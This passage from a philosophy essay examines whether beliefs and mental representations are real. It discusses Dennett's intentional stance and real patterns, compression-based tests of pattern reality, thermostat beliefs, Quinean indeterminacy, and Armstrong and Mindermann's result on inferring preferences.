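Morgan and Piccinini themselves raise a different problem, which is that plants have internal clocks that meet Gallistel's conditions for representation, but plants don't have minds. The clocks match the cycle of day and night, light keeps them on time, and they help the plants turn their leaves towards the sun. Morgan and Piccinini conclude that representation is real and common, and that scientists still have to find out what makes some of it mental. They compare this to the study of life, where biologists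 explained what living things do by mechanisms whose smallest parts aren't alive, rather than by stretching the word "alive" to cover rocks.

Minds, unlike plant clocks, can be directed at things that don't exist. No cell can have the job of tracking centaurs, because there are none to track. Morgan and Piccinini suggest that, to represent a centaur, the brain might combine representations of a man's head and torso, a horse's body, and how they fit together. They admit that this is simplistic. Their case that brains contain representations is therefore much more developed than their explanation of thought.

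### What matchboxes show

Nanay (2019), in *Entity Realism About Mental Representations*, argues that we can know mental representations exist without accepting any theory of them. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who held that physicists have good reason to believe in electrons once they can use them to affect other things, even if every theory of electrons is wrong. Nanay proposes two tests for a mental representation. Changing it must directly change a person's observable behavior, and that change must not be straightforwardly explainable by non-representational processing of sensory input.

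His best experimental evidence comes from a study of how people reach for matchboxes. In Britain, a box of Swan Vestas is 25 per cent larger than a box of Scottish Bluebell. Robert McIntosh and Gemma Lashley asked people to pick up ordinary boxes and replicas of the wrong size. People opened their hands less widely for an enlarged Bluebell box than for a normal Swan Vestas box of the same size, and more widely for a shrunken Swan Vestas box than for a normal Bluebell box. Their grip seemed to depend on what they had learned about each brand as well as on the actual size of the box.

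Nanay concedes that a determined opponent might treat this as a learned response to the colours on the box, so he adds an everyday case. You look at a cup, close your eyes and count to ten. A friend then tells you that she has moved it ten centimetres to the left, and you reach for it fairly successfully. To do this, you have to combine a record of where the cup was relative to your body with what your friend told you. Nanay can't see how anyone could explain that without representations.

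These cases make it hard to deny that something inside people stores information and guides their hands. Egan doesn't deny this, but she disputes whether the content of that information is a property that a theory needs. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, makes a related point about arguments from manipulation. Someone who stubs a toe on a tree has good evidence that the tree exists, but not that ecologists need an account of what it is to be a tree. Nanay himself leaves open whether the states that guide action represent the object, the goal or the movement.

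### Models that scientists need either way

It might not matter to scientists whether content is real. In *Intentional Models as Essential Scientific Tools*, Hochstein (2013) compares descriptions in terms of content to what philosophers of science call phenomenological models, which describe and predict what a system does without describing its parts. One of his examples is Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli's statistical model of how people judge speed. Faint patterns look slower than bold ones moving at the same speed. According to the model, people combine a noisy measurement with an expectation that things move slowly. The fainter the pattern, the noisier the measurement, and the more the expectation lowers the estimate. The model predicts people's judgements without identifying which neurons produce them.

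Hochstein argues that biologists use talk of information in genes in the same way. Changing a single letter of DNA can destroy a gene's instructions without reducing the amount of information it contains, which is all that the engineer's sense of the word measures. So biologists must mean something more like the meaning of a sentence. Thinking of DNA as a code also helped them discover that cells read it in groups of three letters. Hochstein concludes that such models help scientists find mechanisms, and often remain useful afterwards because scientists can use them to make predictions that would take too long to derive from the parts.

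The philosopher Michael Rescorla would object to how Hochstein separates the two kinds of model. Stocker and Simoncelli's model is Bayesian, meaning it treats perception as combining evidence with expectations according to the laws of probability. Rescorla holds that such models identify perceptual states by what they represent, for example as an estimate of a particular speed, and explain them by other states identified in the same way. Egan replies that these models don't yet specify any internal states that could carry the content, and that we must wait for the details before deciding whether content is essential. This reply makes premise 1 a prediction about a future science, and for now some of the best explanations of perception do mention content.

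Richmond offers a reason why such models could work even if content isn't a special property of brains. An engineer who found a strange computer on a beach would probably describe its voltages as ones and zeros, because she could then use logic to model what the circuits do. Neuroscientists similarly use the structure of the environment to model the brain. If a region takes in visual features and reliably responds to faces, the actual relation between those features and faces is a good first model of the region. When someone sees a face in an electrical socket, calling the region's response a misrepresentation marks it as a departure from the model, which scientists can then study or set aside. Richmond deliberately avoids asking what representation is, which may be sensible for understanding how neuroscientists explain things but doesn't settle whether content is real.

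The fact that scientists can't manage without a model doesn't show that what it describes is real. Hochstein, following an argument by the philosopher Robert Batterman, mentions that physicists explain how water freezes by treating it as if it had infinitely many molecules. If Batterman is right, they need this assumption even though they know it is false. So anyone who thinks that beliefs are real because explanations need them must show that they aren't needed in the same way as the infinitely many molecules. In *Minds, models and mechanisms*, Hochstein applies his view to beliefs and desires. He holds that talk of them is essential to the sciences of the mind, but not because it picks out states that those sciences could recognise.

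### From a part that represents to a person who believes

Even if the eye network represents a woman's eye as pointing 20 degrees to the right, she may not believe that it is. She can't report the angle, draw conclusions from it, or correct it if an optician tells her it is wrong. So the network's state isn't a belief by Cummins's standard.

A person's believing something also doesn't imply that some part of her brain represents it. If Schwitzgebel is right that believing something is having a cluster of dispositions, the woman could believe that it is raining although no part of her brain represents just that. The chess program illustrates both points. Its record of the board has content, but this doesn't make the designer's remark about the queen true. If the remark is true, it isn't because some part of the program contains that opinion.

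In *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, Knoll (2015) suggests a reason why content might matter more for beliefs than for the eye network. Much of early vision uses only a limited range of information, and he thinks scientists can explain it as computation without mentioning content. In other mental processes, anything the system has information about could lead it to revise a state, and he argues that scientists then have to identify the state by its content. The woman's belief that it will rain seems to be such a state, since a forecast, a barometer or a neighbour taking in the washing could each change her mind, and these have little in common except their bearing on rain. But a state that is open to revision in this way need not be a belief of the whole person, since Knoll's main example is the system that processes speech sounds, which is only one part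 of the mind.

A rat's map is a harder case. If the same record of its location guides the rat to food when it is hungry and home when it is frightened, and changes when the rat finds a path blocked, then the record does some of what a belief does. That is some reason to say that the rat believes it is near its nest, but Morgan and Piccinini list as an open question how neural representations combine so that we can attribute their content to a whole subject. Nanay says that his argument for representations is compatible with there being no beliefs or desires. His own example of the cup makes this harder to accept than he suggests, because someone who hears that the cup has moved and reaches for the new place has apparently come to believe that it is there.

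Neuroscientists could therefore describe what every part of the brain represents and still never mention a belief. A defender of the argument from omission could accept that the parts represent things and narrow premise 1 to the claim that a complete mechanistic account mentions no beliefs or desires of the whole system. To answer that version, a realist would have to look at what the whole system does.

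## Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a believer, whether or not any part of it corresponds to a belief. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but says only someone who uses a certain strategy of prediction can discern it.

### Three ways to predict a system

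He distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the make-up and assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. They will be wrong if the clock is broken, and they would need the physical stance to predict what it would do if it were full of liquid helium.

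Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, in roughly these steps:

1. Give it the beliefs it ought to have. As a first approximation, these are all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has put within reach.
2. Give it the desires it ought to have, such as food and safety for an animal, along with whatever it believes will help it to get them.
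3. Predict that it will do what is rational, given those beliefs and desires.

False beliefs need more explanation than true ones. A woman may believe there is a snake on a bar stool when there isn't, but only because she seems to see one, and she will have many true beliefs about the bar and the stool. Nobody is perfectly rational either, so the predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and then assumes less where necessary. The predictions are often imprecise but still useful. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, so someone playing against a chess program can assume it wants to win and ignore the other moves.

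Predicting a system's behaviour from beliefs and desires doesn't require any view about how the system works inside. Stich (2011) explains this in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* with two robots from Dennett's early work. One robot, Ruth, has internal processes that closely match those of a woman called Mary. The other, Sally, produces the same actions through a quite different kind of computation. Anyone who can predict what Mary will do from her beliefs and desires can predict what Ruth and Sally will do from the same ones.

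Stich calls Dennett an instrumentalist because Dennett's early work described beliefs as "idealized fictions" for predicting what someone will do. In *True Believers*, Dennett tries to discourage this reading. He says people are free to take the intentional stance or not, but whether it works is an objective fact.

### What the Martians miss

The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection about imaginary Martians who understand people as easily as an engineer understands a thermostat. They could predict everything on Wall Street by calculating what each particle will do, without attributing beliefs to anyone. People would then seem to be believers only from the point of view of less clever observers.

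Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move. But he could have moved them in countless other ways, or another broker could have placed the order, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real regularity. They are like someone who knows every detail of one spark plug but doesn't realise that other devices would work in the same socket.

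He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among many other things, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a crash. The Martian can't understand how the human got the right answer from so little information.

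This is an objection to premise 2 of the argument from omission, the claim that the mechanistic account explains everything the system does. The Martians can explain every event, but they can't explain why so many physically different events would have had the same result.

As with the two black boxes, a defender of the premise can reply that the regularity follows from the workings of the parts, since the Martians could repeat their calculation for every other broker and every other way of placing the order. But this would give them only a very long list of cases that happen to turn out alike. To say what the cases have in common, they would have to group them as ways of ordering shares. Dennett's objection therefore works if a complete account must explain regularities as well as events. It doesn't show that the particles leave anything undetermined, and he doesn't claim that they do.

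Dennett admits a flaw in the story. A Martian who competes with a human is treating at least one human as having beliefs and wanting to win. And since Martians observe, predict and communicate, they must think of themselves in the same way. He concludes that Martians must have the concept of a believer, though they might not notice that it applies to people.

### Bar codes with noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tries to say what makes a pattern real. He prints a frame of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which produces five black bars. He then makes six versions of the frame in which some proportion of the dots, chosen at random, have the wrong colour.

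Suppose someone wants to send one of these frames to a friend. She can always send the colour of each dot in turn, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this the bit map. If the frame is nearly clean, she can use far fewer bits by describing the bars and then listing the wrong dots. Dennett bases his criterion on this difference in length: a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find that description.

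How much she saves depends on how she reports the wrong dots. She could list their positions, which takes log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits, for each one. The best possible code does better. If a proportion p of the dots are wrong, at random, it needs on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits for each dot. When p is 0.1, this is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152, or about 0.47 bits, which comes to 422 bits for the whole frame. The cost of the noise is then as follows, and a short statement of the pattern has to be added in each case:

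| Noise | Wrong dots | Ideal code | List of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 bits | 88 bits |
| 10% | 90 | 422 bits | 883 bits |
| 25% | 225 | 730 bits | 2,208 bits |
| 50% | 450 | 900 bits | 4,416 bits |

At 10 per cent noise, the list of wrong dots takes 883 bits, which leaves only 17 to describe the bars, so beyond roughly that point the list is no better than the bit map. The list is wasteful because it puts the wrong dots in a particular order, which her friend doesn't need to know. There are about 2⁴⁵⁹ ways to order 90 dots, so more than half of the list's bits are used to record the order.

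Dennett describes the noisy frames by listing the exceptions to the bar pattern. For the two frames with 25 per cent noise, such a list would take more than twice as many bits as the bit map. Yet the bars in those frames are easy to see, and the ideal code saves about 170 bits, less the bits needed to describe the bars. Whether a pattern counts as real therefore depends on the best code available, not on the code someone happens to use.

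Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, notes that no general procedure can compute the length of a string's shortest description. So someone can prove that a pattern is real by producing a short description, but failing to find one proves very little.

Dennett says the frame with 50 per cent noise contains no bars, even though he made it with the same program as the others, because mentioning the bars doesn't make the description shorter. But the noise came from a random-number routine, and he says in a footnote that such a routine is itself a short program. Someone who knew the routine and its starting number might be able to reproduce the whole frame from far fewer than 900 bits, using a description that mentions the bars. So by Dennett's own criterion, the bars could be there.

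The criterion rules out tricks such as sending the sixth frame by calling it "F". A system of names would have to cover every possible frame of 900 dots, so a typical name would be 900 bits long.

### From cells to chess

Dennett uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life to move from dots to minds. Each cell in its grid is ON or OFF. At every tick, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are ON. If exactly two are, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are, it will be ON. Otherwise it will be OFF.

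Three ON cells in a row, with no other ON cells nearby, become a column at the next tick. The middle cell has two ON neighbours and stays ON. The cells at the ends have one each and go OFF. The cells just above and below the middle one have three each and come ON. At the following tick, the column becomes a row again.

Applying this rule to every cell always gives the right prediction, but it is slow. A glider is a group of five ON cells that, after four ticks, forms the same shape one cell further along a diagonal. To predict where it will be after 400 ticks, someone using the rule would have to check about 25 cells at every tick, or 10,000 in all. Someone who knows about gliders can say at once that it will have moved 100 cells along the diagonal. There is a small risk that she is wrong, because the glider could collide with stray ON cells and be destroyed.

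The rule doesn't mention gliders, and no cell ever moves. Dennett asks whether gliders really move or only patterns of cells do, and suggests the patterns should count as real either way.

In principle, people can also build a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, out of gliders and other objects such as "eaters", which destroy gliders. By one estimate, a version that could also copy itself would need about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre across, the screen would be three kilometres wide, and anyone far enough away to see the whole machine would see only a haze.

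Suppose this machine is playing chess against itself. An observer who knows which groups of gliders stand for which symbols can ignore the gliders and work out the machine's next state from its program. She will be wrong if debris damages the machine. An observer who also knows that it is playing chess can ignore the program and work out White's best move. This is far quicker, but her prediction may also fail because the program doesn't play very well. Without these shortcuts, Dennett says, she would have to calculate a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. He thinks people save just as much calculation when they predict that someone will duck if a brick comes towards him, instead of tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals through his nerves.

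### Five views of the same pattern

Dennett places five philosophers on a scale, according to how real they think the pattern of belief is:

- Fodor is an "industrial-strength" realist. He thinks that the pattern people see in behaviour must exist in a cleaner form in the brain, as sentences in an inner code.
- Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, is an ordinary realist. He thinks that the pattern is in behaviour, and that two good interpretations of a person differ only as Fahrenheit and Celsius do.
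- Dennett calls himself a mild realist. He also finds the pattern in behaviour, but thinks that two interpretations could be equally good and still disagree about what the person will do.
- Richard Rorty, another American philosopher, comes out as milder than mild. For him, the pattern exists only in the eyes of the people who see it.
- Churchland, at the far end, denies that there are beliefs.

Dennett made his frames by printing clean bars and then adding noise, which fits Fodor's view. He shows that similar bars can also arise in almost the opposite way. He scatters dots so that they are densest around five evenly spaced lines and thin out gradually between them. Then he repeatedly picks three dots, one above another, and gives all three the majority colour. Fairly sharp edges appear, although nothing in the process contained one.

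Dennett thinks that language may make beliefs look more definite than they are. If a man asks for some baked beans and the waiter says "Yes sir. How many?", he will have to name a number, although he had none in mind. People constantly put vague attitudes into definite sentences, which makes it look as though those sentences were in their heads all along. In *True Believers*, Dennett does say that some version of the inner code will probably turn out to exist, since he can't think how else a finite brain could learn so much. But that code would be a second pattern, and someone can doubt it without doubting the pattern in behaviour.

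Dennett argues that folk psychology, unlike astrology, makes reliable predictions. He is responding to Rorty, who might say that folk psychology only seems to work because its users encourage one another to think so. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events and encourage one another. Dennett points out that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, "but only by selling the patterns to others." People rely on predictions based on one another's beliefs all day, for instance when they arrange to meet, and those predictions are usually right.

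Dennett replies to Churchland that a more accurate pattern isn't always better. Jones bets on the next dot by assuming that the bars will continue, and allows for a good many mistakes. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but needs much longer to calculate each bet. Both can get rich, and Jones might get richer. Neuroscientists may likewise find a way of predicting people that is more accurate than folk psychology but so laborious that hardly anyone uses it. Even if people gave up folk psychology, its pattern would still be real by Dennett's criterion, because a second short description doesn't make the first any longer.

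### Does this make too much real?

That last consequence should make us suspicious. Churchland's ancient astronomers described the stars as fixed to a turning sphere. No such sphere existed, but the description let them give every star's position at any hour from one list of positions and one rate of turning, which is much shorter than a separate list for every hour.

Dennett can answer that the regularity in the stars' positions is real, whereas the sphere was something astronomers postulated to explain it. But Churchland could likewise say that the regularity in people's behaviour is real and that people mistakenly postulate beliefs to explain it. He and Dennett would then agree about the regularity but disagree about whether "belief" names that regularity or a supposed cause of it. Kalis and Poslajko are divided by the same question about what ordinary people mean, and showing that a description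 of behaviour can be compressed will not settle it.

Dennett's test also has a technical problem. Someone could describe a clean bar-code frame as a chequerboard plus a short rule for turning the chequerboard back into bars. This roundabout description would still be much shorter than 900 bits. To exclude the chequerboard, Dennett needs to add that mentioning the pattern must help to make the description shorter.

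McAllister (2026) thinks no such repair will work. His essay, *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, is a chapter of *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, edited by Millhouse, Petersen and Ross (2026). He points out that any set of data is the sum of any pattern you like and whatever is left over. Measurements of sea height, for example, contain a flattened globe caused by the earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity, and smaller patterns caused by tides, currents and winds. Scientists treat each of these patterns as real and the rest of the data as noise.

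McAllister argues that we can't use compression to tell which patterns in data have a cause. Suppose that some data contain one pattern with a cause and one without, and that the first gives the shorter description. By changing the other influences on the data, we could make the second pattern give the shorter description next time. He concludes that if any pattern is real, they all are.

But if we arranged things so that the data followed the second pattern, our arrangement would be the pattern's cause, so the example doesn't show that we can use compression to pick out a pattern that nothing produced. A compressible pattern could arise by pure luck, but only rarely. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, and fewer than 2⁸⁸⁰ descriptions that are more than 20 bits shorter than the bit map, so fewer than one frame in a million can be described that briefly.

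McAllister also considers the requirement that a real pattern help to predict new data. He objects that a pattern that fails to do so is still present in the new data, only with more noise, and that any limit on the noise would be arbitrary. But Dennett's frames have a limit that is not arbitrary, because when half the dots are wrong, betting on the bars works no better than tossing a coin.

The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter definition of a real pattern in 2007. As McAllister reports it, a real pattern must support predictions about things nobody has observed yet, and no other real pattern with less "logical depth" can provide the same predictions. Logical depth is roughly the time a computer needs to produce the data from a very short program. Churchland's forecast matters more on this definition than on Dennett's, because beliefs would no longer count as real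 if neuroscientists found a pattern that gave all the predictions of folk psychology with less computing. McAllister complains that the definition allows only one real pattern in any set of data, and that it relies on current physics to determine what a computer could do.

### Short descriptions and quick ones

Ladyman and Ross had a good reason to measure computing time. The shortest exact description of a Game of Life's entire history is probably its first state and Conway's rule. Adding gliders wouldn't shorten that description, but it would greatly reduce the computation needed to predict what happens. If the laws of physics are similarly compact, adding beliefs to an exact physical description wouldn't shorten it either, but would make prediction faster. Dennett states his criterion in terms of how short a description is, although his examples often depend on how quickly it lets us make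 predictions.

The answer depends partly on what the data are. If someone wants to predict only the machine's chess moves, a physical description has to start with the state of several trillion cells. Another description gives the position on the board, which takes about 240 bits, along with the rules of chess, a method for choosing good moves, and a note of the occasions when the machine plays badly. This description is far shorter and quicker to use, but that advantage depends on someone's decision to treat the moves as the data.

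In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, suggests that the speed of prediction may matter to every observer, however clever. He imagines robots built from cells in the Game of Life. They know Conway's rule and the initial state of their world, so they could simulate its whole history. But the simulation would always fall behind, because it runs inside the world it simulates. No shortcut can work in every case either, since a robot that could predict its own future could then do something else. McCarthy thinks, though he says he can't prove it, that a successful robot would have to predict the others by their goals and beliefs. Nozick's Martians can predict without referring to beliefs only because they calculate faster than events happen.

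Gładziejewski replaces the shortest possible description with something people can calculate. For each model of some data, he adds the length of the model to the length of the corrections it needs, and prefers the model with the lowest total. In his simplified example, the data are the sixteen digits 0110111001101110. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits for the model and 10 for the corrections. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 and 2, and copying out the string takes 16, so he prefers the second model, with a total of 10. But repeating "01101110" twice takes only 8 bits and needs no corrections. He doesn't include that model, so the method can't choose it. The method finds the best model that someone has thought of, whereas Dennett's criterion also covers models that nobody has thought of.

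Gładziejewski says that how well a given program describes the data doesn't depend on who uses it, but its users decide how much detail they can do without and how much calculation they can put up with. Dennett notes that if someone rewrote one of his noisy frames as a string of base-16 digits, nobody would notice the bars, and that creatures with other senses might see patterns that people can't. In each case, he says, the pattern is there all along. So beliefs could be independent of observers in the sense that the pattern exists whether or not anyone sees it, even though people talk about this pattern rather than another because it suits their purposes and their powers of calculation.

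### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

If anything that the intentional stance can predict is a believer, then even a lectern is one. In Dennett's example, his lectern could be said to believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there, which predicts that it won't move. Dennett rejects the idea that this makes it a believer, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay where it was, and attributing beliefs to it adds nothing to the prediction.

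Dennett does allow the thermostat perhaps half a dozen beliefs, though hardly beliefs about heat. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so at most it believes that something is too high or too low. Suppose engineers enable it to spot people shivering, hear people say they are cold, use geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is a cold place, and buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs, and it becomes more natural to say that its beliefs are about the temperature of this room. Dennett thinks there is no point at which it suddenly starts to have real beliefs.

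McCarthy also defends ascribing beliefs to a simple thermostat, "partly as a provocation". He says it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people to understand, predict or repair the machine. He gives the thermostat three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on. He prefers the smallest set of beliefs that accounts for what a thing does, which rules out ascribing any to stones.

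McCarthy grants that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat. But the same three beliefs apply to thermostats that measure temperature in different ways. He also found it useful to ascribe beliefs to the thermostats in his home. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether one of them mistakenly believed that it was too cold. The actual cause was a stuck valve, which prevented a controller from turning off the hot water. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy compares calling a thermostat intentional to counting 1 or 2 as a number. He thinks Dennett requires too much of a system before ascribing any beliefs to it, like someone who leaves out 1 to convince sceptics that numbers are worth having.

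In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett asks why anyone should explain an animal's behaviour by what it wants when chemical explanations are deeper and more precise. He says that not knowing the chemistry would be a poor reason, and that a good one is that the animal's wants unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Under what he calls the unity condition, intentional concepts are legitimate only if they unify episodes in this way. He thinks thermostats don't meet this condition.

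For example, a sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus always leads to one movement, so there is no reason to mention what the creature wants. Another animal might chase, dig or climb in response to various sights, sounds and smells, and these occasions might have nothing in common except that each time it could get food by doing what it did. Here the idea that it is after food helps explain its behaviour. It even lets us predict that the animal "will go after that rabbit somehow". To allow for mistakes, Bennett also includes situations that seem to the animal like ones in which the same movement would have brought it food.

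The same test helps us decide what an animal wants. Suppose a monkey gives a warning cry when a leopard is near. If its companions always respond by climbing a tree, perhaps that is all it wants them to do. But if they can use the information in several ways, and the monkey cries out whenever any of these would help them, there is more reason to say that it wants them to know about the leopard.

A single thermostat is like the sea creature. It closes a switch whenever the temperature falls a degree below the setting, and this rule explains everything that its supposed beliefs would explain. McCarthy's point about different kinds of thermostat doesn't change this, because what they share is their job, which the design stance already covers. McCarthy also suggests that the intentional stance may be one form of the design stance. Bennett seems to be right about the simple thermostat, while the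 one that listens to people and shops for fuel has a much better claim to having beliefs. Bennett accepts that this makes belief a matter of degree, but says that some things still have none at all. He also advises Dennett to stop talking about stances, since the word makes it sound as though anyone may ascribe beliefs to anything.

Block's conversation machine is a harder case for Dennett. One could predict its replies very well by treating it as Aunt Bertha, so by Dennett's definition it would be a believer. Dennett says that in practice his definition severely limits what a believer can be like inside, because the number of situations a system must deal with grows far too fast for it to store a response to each. Shieber's calculations support Dennett about any machine we could actually build, but they don't answer Block, because his argument only requires that the machine be possible.

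Bennett's condition also lets us judge the original chess program more exactly. The program captures pieces, gives up pawns, retreats and defends, and often the only thing these moves have in common is that they improve its chances of winning. So there is a good case for saying that it is trying to win. The case for saying that it has an opinion about its queen is weaker. In the version where the program considers its pieces in order of value, "it moves its queen early" describes its behaviour just as well as "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The designer's remark would be better justified if the program also moved pawns out of the queen's way and found another route when an opponent blocked the first.

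## When two interpretations fit the behaviour equally well

The designer who said that the rival chess program thinks it should get its queen out early assumed that it wanted to win. A spectator might say instead that it wants to attack and has no opinion about what wins games. Suppose this is the program whose scoring routine overrates aggressive moves. Whenever it attacks at the wrong moment, the designer says it was mistaken about how to win, while the spectator says it got what it wanted. Both expect the same move in every position. If nothing else favours one interpretation, it is unclear whether either identifies a real property of the program, even if its behaviour contains a pattern that Dennett would count as real.

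### Quine's rabbit

Quine raised this problem about language, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. A rabbit runs past, a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai", and a linguist translates this as "Lo, a rabbit". She tests her translation by asking "Gavagai?" when other animals go by and noting whether the speaker agrees. But wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so the same answers support "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". She could point to the ear, then the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to show that the word refers to the whole animal. But the phrase she translates as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then a yes fits both translations.

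Quine preferred another argument, about whole theories. Two theories of the world can fit every possible observation and still differ about things nobody observes. A linguist who accepts one of them could attribute either to the speaker, because both match what the speaker says about observable things. Noam Chomsky objected that every theory goes beyond its evidence, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that once we accept a theory of nature, it settles the facts about tables, but translation remains open even given "the whole truth about nature". He thought that physical facts fix all the facts, so he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. He still thought people could translate perfectly well and had good practical reasons to choose "rabbit".

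Quine in effect accepts premise 3 of the argument from omission, read as a claim about facts rather than words. But the only physical facts he considers relevant to meaning are people's dispositions to speak and respond. Anyone who thinks the organisation of the brain also matters will say he has left out some of the evidence.

### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson, who was Quine's student, accepted the indeterminacy but thought it harmless. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes from the two numbers that temperature is unreal. He thought two schemes of interpretation could likewise describe the same facts about a person in different words.

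The rule F = 1.8C + 32 converts every Celsius reading into a Fahrenheit one, so correct readings on the two scales can't conflict. The rule also helps us separate facts about the weather from facts about a scale. If the temperature rises from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the number doubles, but in Fahrenheit it rises only from 50 to 68, so the doubling is a fact about the Celsius scale. If the temperature then rises to 25 degrees Celsius, or 77 Fahrenheit, the second rise is half as large as the first on both scales.

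Davidson also discusses someone who calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can say that she means green and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. Either scheme works if he uses it consistently, but her sentence "That emerald is blue" is true under the first and false under the second. This makes the comparison with temperature less convincing. Someone who asks whether it is 32 degrees outside only needs to say which scale they mean, but someone who asks whether the woman is mistaken about emeralds wants to know something about her. Davidson has to say that this question, too, has an answer only within a scheme. That is easier to accept in cases like this, where both schemes lead us to expect the same behaviour.

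### Brown, Jones and Ella

Dennett thinks the analogy is flawed because two good interpretations could also disagree about what a person will do. He imagines that Brown and Jones attribute broadly the same beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella but differ over details, so they sometimes make different predictions. In the most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't.

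Suppose that Jones and Brown each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. They agree 900 times and are right in 850 of those. They disagree 100 times, and each is right in 50, with no pattern that would help either to improve. Each is therefore right 900 times in total. If Ella does kill herself, Brown's prediction is correct, but he has also had to accept 50 failures in cases where Jones was right, perhaps including one about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster.

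Dennett says there doesn't have to be a deeper fact that settles which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs. If Fodor were right, a sentence in her brain could settle it, but Dennett doesn't think the success of folk psychology requires such sentences. He admits that in the last moments before Ella pulls the trigger, the evidence would shift sharply towards Brown's interpretation. Someone who had examined her in enough detail might have predicted this earlier, but that person would have given up the intentional stance and used details that both interpreters had agreed to treat as noise.

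This appeal to noise is principled up to a point. Jones accepted from the start that he would be wrong about one time in ten, and a tragic miss counts as one failed prediction, just as a trivial one does. His defence also has limits. Dennett says an interpretation is in trouble if its defender has to claim, for example, that Ella thought the bullets were foil-wrapped chocolates.

Ella's act is harder to treat as noise. If she pulled the trigger in order to die, she intended to die, at least by then, so Jones missed an intention as well as losing a bet. Dennett could concede this and still say that nothing determines what she intended a month earlier, when she had done nothing to favour either interpretation.

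The two interpretations are also more informative together than either is alone. On the numbers above, someone who consults both interpreters knows when to be confident, because the interpreters are right 94 per cent of the time when they agree. With an ideal code, recording what Ella did takes about 469 bits for someone who has one interpreter's predictions, but only about 379 for someone who has both. Over enough predictions, this saving will exceed the number of bits needed to state the second interpretation. So by the compression criterion, Ella's behaviour contains both patterns, as Dennett says. But she can't both intend and not intend to kill herself, so a pattern can be real even if she lacks some of the beliefs or intentions in it.

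### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a mathematical version of the problem. They ask whether a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. They describe a person by two functions:

- A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person values it.
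- A planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour. It includes all of the person's rationality, biases and errors.

The person's policy, π, specifies what they would do in every situation. A planner p and a reward function R fit the person if p(R) = π.

Take an agent that always picks A over B. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the option with the higher value | 1 | 0 | A |
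| Anti-rational: picks the option with the lower value | −1 | 0 | A |
| Habit: picks A whatever the values are | 0 | 0 | A |

The rational agent wants A and gets it. The anti-rational agent wants B but always acts against that goal, while the agent with the habit doesn't want anything.

Watching the agent make more choices won't settle which interpretation is right. If it also picks B over C and A over C, it could be a rational agent that values A most and C least, or an anti-rational agent that values them in the opposite order. Every reward function fits every policy, because a planner could ignore the rewards and produce that policy anyway.

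Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with a harmless ambiguity. If someone doubles all the values, or adds the same amount to each, the agent still prefers the same things, much as changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day is warmer. But reversing the values changes what the agent prefers, so someone who wanted to help it would give it A on one interpretation and B on another.

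### Does the simplest interpretation win?

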